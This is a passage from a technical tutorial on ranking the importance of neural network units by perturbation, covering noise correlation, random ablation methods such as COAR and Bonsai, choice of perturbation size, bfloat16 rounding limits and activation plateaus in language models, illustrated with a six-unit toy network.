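Larger noise can reveal importance that the gradient misses. Unit C of the six-unit network has an activation of 3 and a gradient of zero, because its term in the score is flat above 1. Noise with C's own standard deviation, 1.12, occasionally pushes the activation below 1, and the root-mean-square change in the score is 0.46. Unit B has a gradient of 10, but noise with its own standard deviation, 0.05, produces only a slightly larger change of 0.5.

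### Noise in all units at once

The other procedure disturbs every unit in the same pass and separates their contributions afterwards:

1. Run the intact network and record the class score.
2. Draw an independent random number ξ(i) for each unit i, add it to the unit's activation, run the network again and record the change in the score, ΔS.
3. Multiply ΔS by each unit's own random number.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and average the products for each unit.

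If raising a unit's activation raises the score, its random number and ΔS will tend to have the same sign, so the average product will be positive. For small noise, the change in the score is the sum of what all the units contribute, where g(j) is the gradient for unit j:

ΔS ≈ Σ g(j)·ξ(j).

Multiplying by ξ(i) and averaging gives

E[ξ(i)·ΔS] ≈ Σ g(j)·E[ξ(i)·ξ(j)].

The averages on the right are the covariances of the noise. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) point out in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* that the procedure therefore returns the gradient multiplied by the noise covariance matrix. If the noise is independent across units, only the j = i term remains. It equals σ(i)²·g(i), so dividing by the variance σ(i)² gives the gradient. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* that this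 estimate is unbiased for small noise, meaning that its average equals the true gradient.

For Gaussian noise there is an exact result at any size. The Gaussian density p satisfies ξ·p(ξ) = −σ²·p′(ξ), so integrating by parts gives, for one unit,

E[ξ·s(a + ξ)] = −σ² ∫ s(a + ξ)·p′(ξ) dξ = σ² ∫ s′(a + ξ)·p(ξ) dξ.

The last integral is the gradient averaged over the noisy activations. Dividing by σ² therefore gives the gradient of a smoothed score, the average class score of the noisy network.

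When all units are noisy, noise in the other units can change a unit's average gradient. For example, units D and E both have a value of 1 and share a term that is flat once their sum exceeds 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to D alone gives D an average gradient of 0.07. Adding noise of the same size to both units raises this to 0.24, because their sum drops below 1 more often.

Subtracting the intact score in step 2 doesn't change the average estimate, but it greatly reduces the scatter. The six-unit network scores 18, so with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, skipping the subtraction would add an error of about 18/0.01 = 1,800 to each single-pass estimate, when the largest gradient is 10. Some hardware is always noisy and can't produce an intact score. For such hardware, *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) uses the average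 of several noisy passes instead.

Adding noise to several layers at once needs more care, because later layers also receive the noise from earlier ones. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2026) also describes a version that correlates the score with the total change in each activation instead of the noise added there. This is useful if the added noise can't be observed, but the total changes of different units are correlated, so each unit's estimate includes the gradients of other units, weighted by their covariance. For a ranking, it is better to use the added noise, and to perturb one layer at a time if the noise is large.

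### Scaling the noise to each unit

The covariance multiplies the gradient, so the size of a unit's noise can decide its rank. It seems natural to give each unit noise whose standard deviation matches the unit's own, so that no unit moves much further than it normally does. The table shows what the procedure would return for the six-unit network after very many passes, for different ways of dividing the result.

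| Unit | Gradient | Standard deviation of noise | Not divided | Divided by the standard deviation | Divided by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 1.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| F | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

A ranks first unless we divide by the variance, in which case B does. With no division, B falls below the redundant units D and E. An ordinary correlation coefficient gives the ranking in the fifth column, because it divides once by the standard deviation of the noise. It also divides by the standard deviation of ΔS, but this is the same for every unit and doesn't affect the ranking.

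The fifth column shows how much the score responds when a unit varies by its usual amount, which is normally more useful for ranking. The last column shows the response per unit of activation, like the plain gradient. The ranking depends on how the noise is scaled and what the result is divided by, so a report of "noise correlation" doesn't specify the ranking unless it includes both.

### The number of passes

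ΔS contains the noise of every unit, and for any one unit the contributions of all the others are random error. Oripov and colleagues derive the variance of the estimated gradient of unit i after k passes:

variance(i) = (1/k)·[(κ − 1)·g(i)² + Σ g(j)²·σ(j)²/σ(i)²], with the sum running over all j other than i.

The constant κ is the average fourth power of the noise divided by σ⁴. It is 3 for Gaussian noise and 1 for noise that is always +σ or −σ. If all n units get equal noise, the variances add up to a total squared error of (n + κ − 2)/k times the squared length of the gradient, so the type of noise matters very little when n is large. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula.

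For Gaussian noise, Kang and colleagues turn the error into an approximate cosine between the estimated and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated:

cosine² ≈ k/(k + n + 1).

With 1,000 units, 100 passes give a cosine of about 0.30, 1,000 passes about 0.71, and 10,000 passes about 0.95. Disturbing the units one at a time takes 1,001 passes, including one for the intact network, and has no sampling error.

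Part of this disadvantage comes from the averaging in step 4. One can instead use least squares to fit ΔS as a linear function of the random numbers. If the score responds linearly, this recovers all 1,000 gradients exactly from 1,000 noisy passes. With 100 passes, regression raises the cosine only from 0.30 to 0.32, because 100 measurements can't determine 1,000 unknowns.

Random noise compares better with testing units one at a time when a few units dominate. Suppose one unit out of 1,000 has a gradient of 1 and the rest have gradients of 0. After 100 passes with random noise, the errors in the other units' estimated gradients are about 0.1, so the important unit stands out. Testing 100 randomly chosen units one at a time would have only a 10% chance of finding it.

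A high cosine also doesn't show that the lower part of a ranking is accurate. With equal noise, every unit's estimate has about the same error, regardless of the size of its gradient. After 10,000 passes for 1,000 units, this error is about a third of the root-mean-square gradient. The cosine is then 0.95, but units with gradients well below the error will still be in nearly random order.

Unequal noise makes this worse if one divides by the variance. In the table, unit F gets noise of only 0.01, while A gets 1. Estimating F's gradient of 1 to within 0.1 would take about 4 million passes, mostly because of A's noise. Giving all units equal noise and then multiplying each estimate by its unit's standard deviation is much more efficient, at least where the score is close to linear.

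In classifiers of clothing images, Oripov and colleagues found that the number of passes needed to reach a cosine of 0.95 grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters when they added the noise to activations. The number needed to train to 80% accuracy depended far less on network size, varying less than tenfold while size varied more than a thousandfold. Training can tolerate poor estimates because errors in one step partly cancel against errors in later ones. A ranking has no later steps to cancel its errors, so success in training is weak evidence that noise scores rank units well.

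By the same formula, reaching a cosine of 0.95 for the 250,880 neurons of the Qwen language model would take about 2.5 million passes, even if noise were added at only one token, whereas a single backward pass gives the exact gradients.

### Noise along the directions that activity occupies

The activations of a layer usually don't vary in all possible ways. Many units rise and fall together, so a layer with thousands of units may use only a few hundred directions. Kang and colleagues confine the noise to these directions, which they find with principal component analysis, a method that identifies the directions of greatest variation. If the columns of a matrix U are d such directions, each perpendicular to the others and of length 1, the noise is

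ξ = U·ζ,

where ζ contains d independent Gaussian random numbers. The correlation now returns UUᵀg, the part of the gradient that lies within those directions. If α is the share of the gradient's squared length in that part, then

cosine² ≈ α·k/(k + d + 1).

Suppose 1,000 units vary along 50 directions that contain 80% of the gradient's squared length. After 100 passes, noise restricted to those directions gives a cosine of about 0.73, compared with 0.30 for ordinary noise. But its cosine can never exceed √0.8, or about 0.89, and ordinary noise overtakes it after about 3,700 passes. Here too, disturbing the network along each of the 50 directions separately is more efficient than using random noise, because it reaches 0.89 in 51 passes.

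Kang and colleagues expect α to be large because training changes the weights that lead out of a layer in proportion to the layer's activations, so these changes lie within the directions that the activations have occupied. The response to noise outside those directions mainly reflects the network's initial random weights. Confining the noise to those directions also makes later layers less likely to receive combinations of activations that did not occur during training, the kind of false information that Li and Janson call spoofing.

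In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients became more aligned with these directions during training, but it took substantially more directions to cover a given share of the gradient than the same share of the variation in activations. A unit that varies little can still have a large gradient.

The six-unit network is an extreme case. If its units vary independently, the directions of greatest variation are C, A, D and E, which account for 99.9% of the variance. Noise added only in these directions never reaches B or F, whose gradients make up 96% of the gradient's squared length, so B would score zero instead of 10. This matters much less for ranking units by gradient times standard deviation, because B's value is then only 0.5.

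Units that always move together are a bigger problem for a ranking. Suppose two units always have equal activations, but only one affects the score, with a gradient of 4. The noise can only raise or lower both at once, so each gets an importance estimate of 2. Running more passes will not show which one the later layers use.

Kang and colleagues tested the method as a learning rule, not as a way to rank units. Using 512 directions for the 16,384 activations in the first layer, it trained the CIFAR-10 classifier to a higher accuracy than ordinary noise did and came close to backpropagation. It also beat ordinary noise in AlexNet on ImageNet, but backpropagation was better. These results show that the estimates are good enough to improve a network, but not that they put the individual units in the right order, which the example of the two inseparable units gives a reason to doubt.

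### Noise in activations and noise in weights

Most research on these estimates comes from attempts to train networks without backpropagation. There, adding noise to activations (or to the sums that feed them) is called node perturbation, and adding it to weights is called weight perturbation. *Gradient-Free Training of Recurrent Neural Networks using Random Perturbations* (García Fernández, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) gives formulas for both. Each formula multiplies the noise by the change in the loss and divides by the noise variance. Node perturbation also multiplies by the input to each weight to estimate the weight's gradient.

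Noise in the weights requires more passes than noise in the activations because it uses more independent random numbers. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights but only 1,000 activations. After 10,000 passes, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.95 with activation noise and 0.10 with weight noise. Hübotter and colleagues find that activation noise lowers the variance by a factor equal to the number of inputs per unit. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) derives the same pattern, with the added variance growing as n² for weight noise and as n for activation noise. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) also reports lower variance for activation noise.

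Simpler patterns of weight noise don't solve this problem. Kang and colleagues consider noise made by multiplying one random number per row of the weight matrix by one per column, so that 2,000 random numbers disturb all million weights. The squared error after one pass is 1,004,003 times the squared length of the gradient, slightly more than the 1,000,001 for fully independent noise. The error remains this large because there are still a million gradients to estimate.

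Activation noise can lose its advantage in convolutional networks, where a few weights produce many activations. In one network that Oripov and colleagues trained, the first layer had 480 parameters and 37,632 activations. But that layer has only 48 channels, and ranking them requires only one random number per channel. Adding that number to every activation in a channel estimates the sum of the channel's gradients. Multiplying the whole channel by a random factor close to 1 estimates its gate gradient.

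Weight noise is computationally demanding because it uses an independent random number for each weight. Gate noise is equivalent to multiplying all of a unit's outgoing weights by one random factor, so applying noise to weights is not in itself the cause.

Another exception arises when one can observe only the total loss over a batch of inputs. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) notes that activation noise can vary between examples, while weight noise stays fixed over the batch. Adding separate noise to 1,000 units on each of 100 inputs puts 100,000 unknowns into a single total. Recording the class score separately for each input avoids this. In a language model, however, one score may depend on noise at every token, so separate noise at 100 tokens multiplies the number of unknowns by 100.

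### Switching units off at random

The noise in a gate can also be large. If each gate is randomly set to 1 or 0, the procedure ablates random groups of units, and regression can again separate their contributions. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces a method of this kind called COAR. COAR sets the weights of a random 5–10% of a network's components to zero, records the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, and repeats this many times. A linear regression then gives each component a score for each image.

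| Network | Components | Random groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 200,000 |

Removing each filter of the ResNet-18 separately would take only 2,306 runs. COAR uses about 22 times as many to estimate the average effect of removing a component when some of the others are also missing. If each unit of the six-unit network had a 10% chance of being off, removing D would lower the score by 3 whenever E was also off, so the average drop would be 0.3, compared with 0 when only D is removed.

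Shah and colleagues tested the scores by adding them up to predict the effects of removing new random groups. For every group size they tried, COAR's predictions correlated better with the measured effects than predictions from single removals, weight times gradient, conductance or internal influence. This is good evidence that COAR predicts the effects of removing groups, which is what its regression fits. It doesn't show that COAR is better for finding the effect of removing one unit, which single removals measure directly.

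*Everybody Prune Now* (Kolawole, Dery and colleagues, 2024) uses far fewer runs. Its method, Bonsai, prunes language models by removing random groups of attention heads and neurons and fitting a regression to the resulting performance. Each stage has about 70,000 candidates and at most about 1,000 random groups, so the data alone can't determine the importance scores. Bonsai therefore also uses a preliminary score, based on weights and activations, that takes little compute. It protects the units that score highest from removal and is more likely to switch off those that score lower.

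Both parts contributed. When Kolawole and colleagues removed half of Llama-2 7B, perplexity rose from 5.11 to 405.7 with the preliminary score alone, 146.6 with random groups but no regression, and 61.6 with both. Those results used 200 groups. With 1,000 groups perplexity fell to 22.1, and with 50 the pruned model failed completely. A rough ordering may be enough for pruning, which needs only a set of units that the model can do without, but interpreting the scores of individual neurons from so few runs would be risky.

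### When noise is worth the cost

Noise has no advantage for estimating the gradient when gradients are available. Even without gradients, changing units one at a time is better than adding noise for a few thousand units, unless a rough search for a few dominant ones is enough.

Avoiding gradients saves memory, because backpropagation has to store the activations of the whole network, whereas a forward pass can discard them as it goes. Kolawole and colleagues put the memory needed to prune a 7-billion-parameter model at about 20 gigabytes for Bonsai and 80 to 160 for most of the gradient-based methods they list. Bonsai is slower, however, taking up to four hours. After retraining, its pruned models matched or beat those from two gradient-based methods on average, though differences in the retraining data make that comparison less certain.

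Some systems don't provide useful gradients. Hübotter and colleagues give brain-inspired chips, physical hardware and networks with non-differentiable parts as examples. Performance measures that change in jumps, such as accuracy and BLEU, don't provide useful gradients either. Suppose a score is 1 when a unit's activation exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. At an activation of 0.8 the gradient is zero, so a gradient method would rate the unit as unimportant. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a smoothed gradient of 1.21, because the noise sometimes pushes the activation past the threshold.

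Noise can also be useful for ordinary classifiers when the question is how changes of a realistic size affect the score. It averages over many possible changes around the current activation, including some that cross a bend in the score, as with unit C. If gradients are available, one can get the same smoothed gradient by running backpropagation on a few noisy copies of the network and averaging the results. Each copy gives estimates for all units, so correlating noise with the score is better only when backpropagation is impossible or impractical.

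## How large the perturbation should be

Noise, shifts and partial scaling all require choosing a perturbation size. If it is too small, rounding error hides the change in the class score. If it is too large, it pushes the unit to activations it never reaches on real inputs. Even between these limits, different sizes can give different rankings, because some units normally vary much more than others and the score may change nonlinearly or in jumps.

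### One step for all units

In the six-unit network, a shift of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for unit A, two standard deviations for B and ten for F. Ranking the units by their responses to this shift therefore compares a routine change in A with one that would almost never occur in F.

A mismatch in scale between a perturbation and the channels it changes can greatly reduce a real network's accuracy. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) ablated whole blocks of image classifiers, then shuffled the resulting changes among the channels. Shuffling keeps the total size of the change but puts large values into channels that are normally small. In the first layer of the DeiT classifier, the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, while the real ablation lowered it by 1.4. Shuffling also scrambles any pattern across the channels,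 so the mismatch in scale may not explain the whole gap.

### Five scales

| Scale | Question it answers | Units it suits badly |
|---|---|---|
| The same step for all | How steep is the score per unit of activation? | Units with an unusually small or large range |
| A fraction of the activation | How much does the unit's present output contribute? | Silent units, nearly constant units |
| Standard deviation | How much does the score move when the unit varies by its usual amount? | Sparse, skewed and two-peaked units |
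| Distance between two quantiles | The same, leaving out rare values | Sparse units |
| Distance to the activation on another input | What would change if the unit responded as it does to that input? | Units that rarely change, unless one uses many inputs |

A gate changes each unit by a fraction of its own activation. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) multiplied the outgoing weights of selected neurons by 0, 1 and 2, which removes, keeps or doubles their contribution. Scaling cannot change a unit whose activation is zero, and it changes nearly constant units too much. A tenth of F's activation is 0.5, which is fifty times its standard deviation. Some neurons in language models are also nearly constant. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B by their effect when set to zero. The median magnitude of their activations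 was 2.53, but they typically varied from their mean by only 0.12 between questions. A 10% cut would shift such a neuron by about twice its usual deviation.

The standard deviation avoids both problems. Morcos and colleagues used it when they added noise to every unit of their image classifiers, scaling the noise by the variance of each unit's activations over the training set. It works well for units whose activations cluster around a mean, but many do not. A unit that is 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 1, a tenth of the distance between its two values. Unit D is either 0 or 1, so moving it by its standard deviation of 0.5 gives it a value it never takes.

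A unit with skewed activations should be perturbed by different amounts up and down. Suppose the activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that small values are common and large ones rare. The standard deviation is also 1, but the median is 0.69, so subtracting one standard deviation from the median gives −0.31, which a ReLU unit cannot output. Quantiles give better step sizes. From the median, the step down to the 10th percentile is 0.59 and the step up to the 90th is 1.61.

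Quantiles work poorly for setting the perturbation size of sparse units. C is 0 on five inputs in six, so its 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0, and a perturbation scaled by the distance between them would leave C unchanged. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 3 apart, which is a suitable size for C, but they are also equal for any unit that is active on fewer than one input in ten.

Moving a unit all the way to its activation on another input is the same as resampling, which is noisy but works for an activation distribution of any shape. If the distribution has two peaks, moving the unit only part of the way can again leave it between them.

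The size can also come from the weights. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) sets the magnitude of every weight in a neuron's weight vector to their average magnitude and keeps the signs. Relative to removing the neuron, the size of this change is the standard deviation of the magnitudes divided by their root mean square, which is always less than 1 and is about 0.6 for normally distributed weights. The method tests whether the differences in magnitude among a neuron's weights matter. Setting the size requires no data, but this also means the size is unrelated to how much the neuron varies.

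For most units, the standard deviation of the unit's activation is the best single perturbation size. For a sparse unit, the distance between zero and a typical active value is more meaningful.

### Rounding sets the lower limit

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) puts the format's precision at about three decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart.

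Cutting unit A's activation by 1% lowers the class score from 18 to 17.96. In bfloat16, 17.96 rounds to 18, so A seems to have no effect. A 2% cut lowers the score to 17.92, which rounds to 17.875, so the measured effect is 0.125 instead of 0.08. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near 18 are about 0.000002 apart, so both effects are measured accurately.

Rounding can erase a small perturbation before it affects the score. Bfloat16 numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so adding F's standard deviation of 0.01 to its activation of 5 leaves the activation at exactly 5.

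Networks round at every layer, and the errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change with the batch size. Yavuz ran three language models in bfloat16 and repeated some of the interventions on groups of neurons with a different batch size. The largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Exact ties between two logits were also frequent. Even removing a single neuron completely may be too small a change. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that the median effect was about a quarter of the rounding floor.

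Researchers may not need to measure this floor separately for every setting. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) studied the disturbance from changing the batch size. Its typical size varied by only 3% between batch sizes of 2 and 64, and by about 5% between positions in the text. It was eight times as large in bfloat16 as in fp16, another 16-bit format, as expected from fp16's three extra binary digits of precision.

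The simplest remedy is to run the whole network in 32-bit arithmetic. Converting only the finished score does not help, because the digits are already lost. Another remedy is to average over inputs. If scores vary from input to input, a true change of 0.04 will push about a third of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those will appear to change by 0.125, so the average change will still be about 0.04. Estimating it to within 10% would take around 200 inputs if the final rounding were the only error.

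### Rounding error against curvature error

Without backpropagation, one can estimate a gradient by dividing the change in the score by a small step h in the activation. A larger step reduces the effect of rounding, but it also brings in more of the curvature. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, derive the best compromise. Suppose that each computed score s(a) is wrong by at most ε. For the one-sided difference (s(a + h) − s(a))/h, and leaving out higher-order terms,

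error ≤ ½·|s″|·h + 2ε/h, which is smallest at h = 2√(ε/|s″|).

The two-sided difference (s(a + h) − s(a − h))/(2h) takes two perturbed passes per unit instead of one, but the curvature cancels and only the third derivative remains:

error ≤ |s‴|·h²/6 + ε/h, which is smallest at h = (3ε/|s‴|)^(1/3).

Suppose the whole score is near 18 for the unit that contributes a², with its gradient of 6 and curvature of 2. In bfloat16, ε is half the spacing between adjacent representable numbers, or 0.0625. The best one-sided step is 0.35, and the error can reach 0.71, or 12% of the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, the best step is about 0.0014 and the error is at most 0.003. The two-sided difference is much more accurate in bfloat16 because the third derivative of a² is zero, which leaves only rounding error. With a step of 1, that error is at most 0.0625, or 1% of the gradient.

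The best step depends on the curvature, so it differs between units. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) accordingly computes a separate step for each variable. The curvature is usually unknown, however, and Shi and colleagues propose a search that does not require it. One computes

ratio = |s(a + 4h) − 4s(a + h) + 3s(a)| / (8ε).

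The slope cancels in the numerator, leaving six times the curvature times h². The search increases h if the ratio is below 1.5, where rounding dominates, and decreases it if the ratio is above 6, where curvature dominates. For the unit that contributes a², the ratio, ignoring rounding, is 24h², so the search accepts steps between 0.25 and 0.5, which includes the best step.

The search needs an upper limit on h when the response is a straight line. For A, the ratio stays near zero at any step, so the search would keep enlarging h indefinitely. The formula also fails for C, because zero curvature makes any step look safe, but a downward step of more than 2 crosses the bend.

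Curvature causes error only if the aim is to estimate the gradient. To measure what happens when a unit's activation drops by one standard deviation, the perturbation should be that size, and the score should include the effect of curvature.

### Real activations set the upper limit

Noise of one standard deviation in C changes the class score by 0.46 (root mean square), but noise of three standard deviations changes it by about 5.6, more than the 4-point drop from removing C. The noise is added after the ReLU, and on 19% of draws it pushes C below zero. The later layers then receive a signal with the wrong sign, and the score falls further than it would if C were removed.

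Resetting negative values to zero after adding the noise prevents this and reduces the change from 5.6 to 1.85. If a unit's range also has an upper limit, values above it can be reset to that limit. These resets keep a unit from looking more important than its real values allow.

Adding noise to all units at once can produce unrealistic activations for the layer, even if the noise in each unit stays within the limits for a single unit. If the noise in each unit has the same standard deviation as the unit's activation, the layer's activation vector moves 71% of the distance between its values on two random inputs, with both distances measured as root mean squares. This usually produces a combination of activations that no input produces.

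### Plateaus in language models

Some large perturbations have little effect on a language model's predictions. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the vector of 768 numbers per token that every layer reads and adds to. They took the vector for the last token of a short text at an early layer and rotated it in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately. They called the region of little change around a real activation a plateau and suggested that the network may be correcting small errors, though they warned that there might be trivial explanations.

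They also reported that the plateau ended sooner in the direction of another real activation than in a random direction. Later work has cast doubt on this second result. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that moving from activation x towards activation y means adding y − x, which removes part of x. They replaced these directions with differences between two other activations. The new directions had almost the same effect as random directions with the covariance of real activations, though random directions without that covariance still had less effect. Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the original result.

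*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) revives the idea in a more modest form. It reports plateaus in six newer language models and compares directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. The response is modelled as depending on the sum of the components along the two directions, each raised to a power p. If p is 2, splitting a change between two equally sensitive directions makes no difference. The measured p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The difference is measurable but small, since at 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a change in one direction to end the plateau.

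Plateaus also appear when the perturbation moves toward another text's activation instead of in a random direction. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in 50 steps from the activation for one text to that for another, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output barely changed at first, changed sharply somewhere in the middle, then barely changed again. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while randomly initialised models gave an almost straight line. Between similar texts, the response of a small model was also close to a straight line. In three example pairs, the difference between two logits followed the same pattern as the output, so plateaus affect class scores as well. Gemma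 was an exception among the models they tried.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large were flatter and jumps were sharper when more layers separated the perturbation from the measurement. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks fixed removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs fixed changed little.

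### From whole vectors to single units

All of these experiments moved a whole activation vector, so their angles and distances can't be applied directly to a single neuron. Dividing the effect by the number of dimensions doesn't give the effect of a single neuron either. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that halving thousands of dimensions of the residual stream changed the predictions about as much as randomising roughly four dimensions close to the output.

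Changing a single unit normally moves the activation vector very little. In a layer of 3,072 units that vary independently and by equal amounts, moving one unit by its standard deviation covers about 1.3% of the typical distance between two inputs, so the vector will almost always stay on the plateau. A small effect may therefore mean that later layers suppress changes of that size, even though they use the unit's information when it changes along with other units.

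A unit in an early layer has more MLP blocks after it to dampen a small change, so small perturbations may place late units higher in a ranking of the whole network. A larger perturbation could change this.

Lee and Heimersheim's correction suggests that removing what is already there disturbs a model more than adding something else, so one should test each unit upwards and downwards separately. No single threshold will suit every unit. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivity varied up to about 70-fold, so the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive crossed it at tiny angles. They had to set the threshold separately for each pair.

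### Small noise and large noise

Very large perturbations create a different problem by making the result independent of the input. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) added Gaussian noise to the activations of every layer in image classifiers and recorded the predicted class over many runs. With little noise, the predictions depended on the image. At a noise level of 0.2, a typical picture of a horse was still classified as a horse, while an unusual one was already being classified as a bird or an airplane. With a lot of noise, every image gave the same distribution of predictions.

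Their explanation for ReLU networks is short. For a fixed random draw and a noise level σ, one can write the logits as

logits = σ·u + e(x),

where u depends on the weights and the draw but not on the input x, and e(x) has a fixed upper bound. Dividing everything by σ does not change which logit is largest, and e(x)/σ shrinks towards zero as σ grows. What remains is a property of the network. In classifiers with a backdoor, meaning that an attacker had tampered with the training data to make a hidden trigger produce a chosen class, most runs at high noise ended in that class even without the trigger. The effect was weaker in vision transformers.

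The same thing happens when we perturb one unit at a time. If we lower each activation in the six-unit network by 100, ignoring the limit at zero, the score falls by 1,000 for B, 392 for C, 297 for D or E, 200 for A and 100 for F. This is the order of the weights (10, 4, 3, 2 and 1), and it would be the same on any other input. A ranking from very large perturbations is therefore close to a ranking by weights, and has the weaknesses that Mozer and Smolensky described in 1988.

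Ren and colleagues used one σ for all units and layers, but the same σ can be large for one unit and negligible for another. The noise level at which the regime changes therefore has no general meaning.

### A sweep over several sizes

No formula gives the right size for every unit, so the safest approach is to try several sizes. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, did this for whole vectors, taking 100 steps of 0.5 where a typical vector had a length of about 56. They located the end of each plateau at the steepest point of the curve. The plateaus were clear when they measured the distance between final-layer activations, but tended to be hidden when they measured the change in predicted probabilities. They also ran the sweep with steps proportional to the distance from the target, because that distance affected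 where the jump came.

For single units, a sweep could go as follows:

1. Record each unit's activations on a reference set, including its standard deviation, its 10th and 90th percentiles, its lowest and highest values and how often it is zero.
2. Run the intact network on the same inputs with two batch sizes. The difference between the scores is the rounding floor. Ignore effects smaller than about three times this floor, a margin that Yavuz used for interactions between neurons.
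3. Perturb each unit by 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations, up and down, without leaving its recorded range. For a sparse unit, add a step to zero or to a typical active value.
4. Plot the effect against the size. A straight line means that the size hardly matters for that unit. A flat stretch followed by a jump means that the ranking depends on which side of the jump one measures.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the rankings at neighbouring sizes, and keep the range of sizes over which it stays high.

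The starting size depends on the model. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), each model had a minimum noise level below which nothing changed, and for some models the experiment needed extra noise levels where the results shifted abruptly. Testing five sizes in two directions takes ten forward passes per unit for each batch, so a sweep of a large model would cover only the top candidates and a random sample of the rest.

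The table shows how much the class score drops when the activation of each unit in the six-unit network falls by a multiple of its standard deviation, but not below zero.

| Standard deviations | A | B | C | D or E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.03 |

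In bfloat16, only A would show any effect in the first row, and F would show none in any row. From 0.1 to 1 standard deviation, A ranks first, B second and F third. C moves ahead of F by 2 standard deviations, passes B just beyond that, and ties with A at 3.

A ranking can be stable across perturbation sizes and still be wrong about a unit like C. C's most common value, zero, lies 2.7 standard deviations below its activation on this input. A sweep that stopped at 1 standard deviation would give a stable order but miss the drop to zero, the only change C ever undergoes, which is why sparse units need the extra step. A published ranking should include the scale, the range of perturbation sizes over which the order held, and the units that changed places outside that range.

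## How far the methods agree

The six-unit network is small enough that every score can be computed exactly, yet nearly every method ranks its units differently. The table lists the scores for the input studied. The noise column gives the root-mean-square change in the class score when noise is added to one unit at a time, with the same standard deviation as that unit's activation. The last column gives each unit's activation multiplied by its average gradient as all six activations are raised together from zero.

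| Unit | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Gradient × standard deviation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Noise | Path average × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.46 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| F | 1 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 5 |

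B leads by gradient because its term is the steepest, but its activation is always small, so it leads no other column.

Unit F ranks first under gradient times activation, zero ablation and path average. These methods compare a unit's activation with zero, so they count all of F's nearly constant contribution of 5 points. Unit A ranks first under the noise method and gradient times standard deviation, which measure how much the score changes when a unit varies by its usual amount.

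Mean ablation also leaves out F's constant contribution, but it ties C with A because C's mean lies below the bend in C's term. The path average gives the same order as zero ablation, except that D and E get credit for their shared term.

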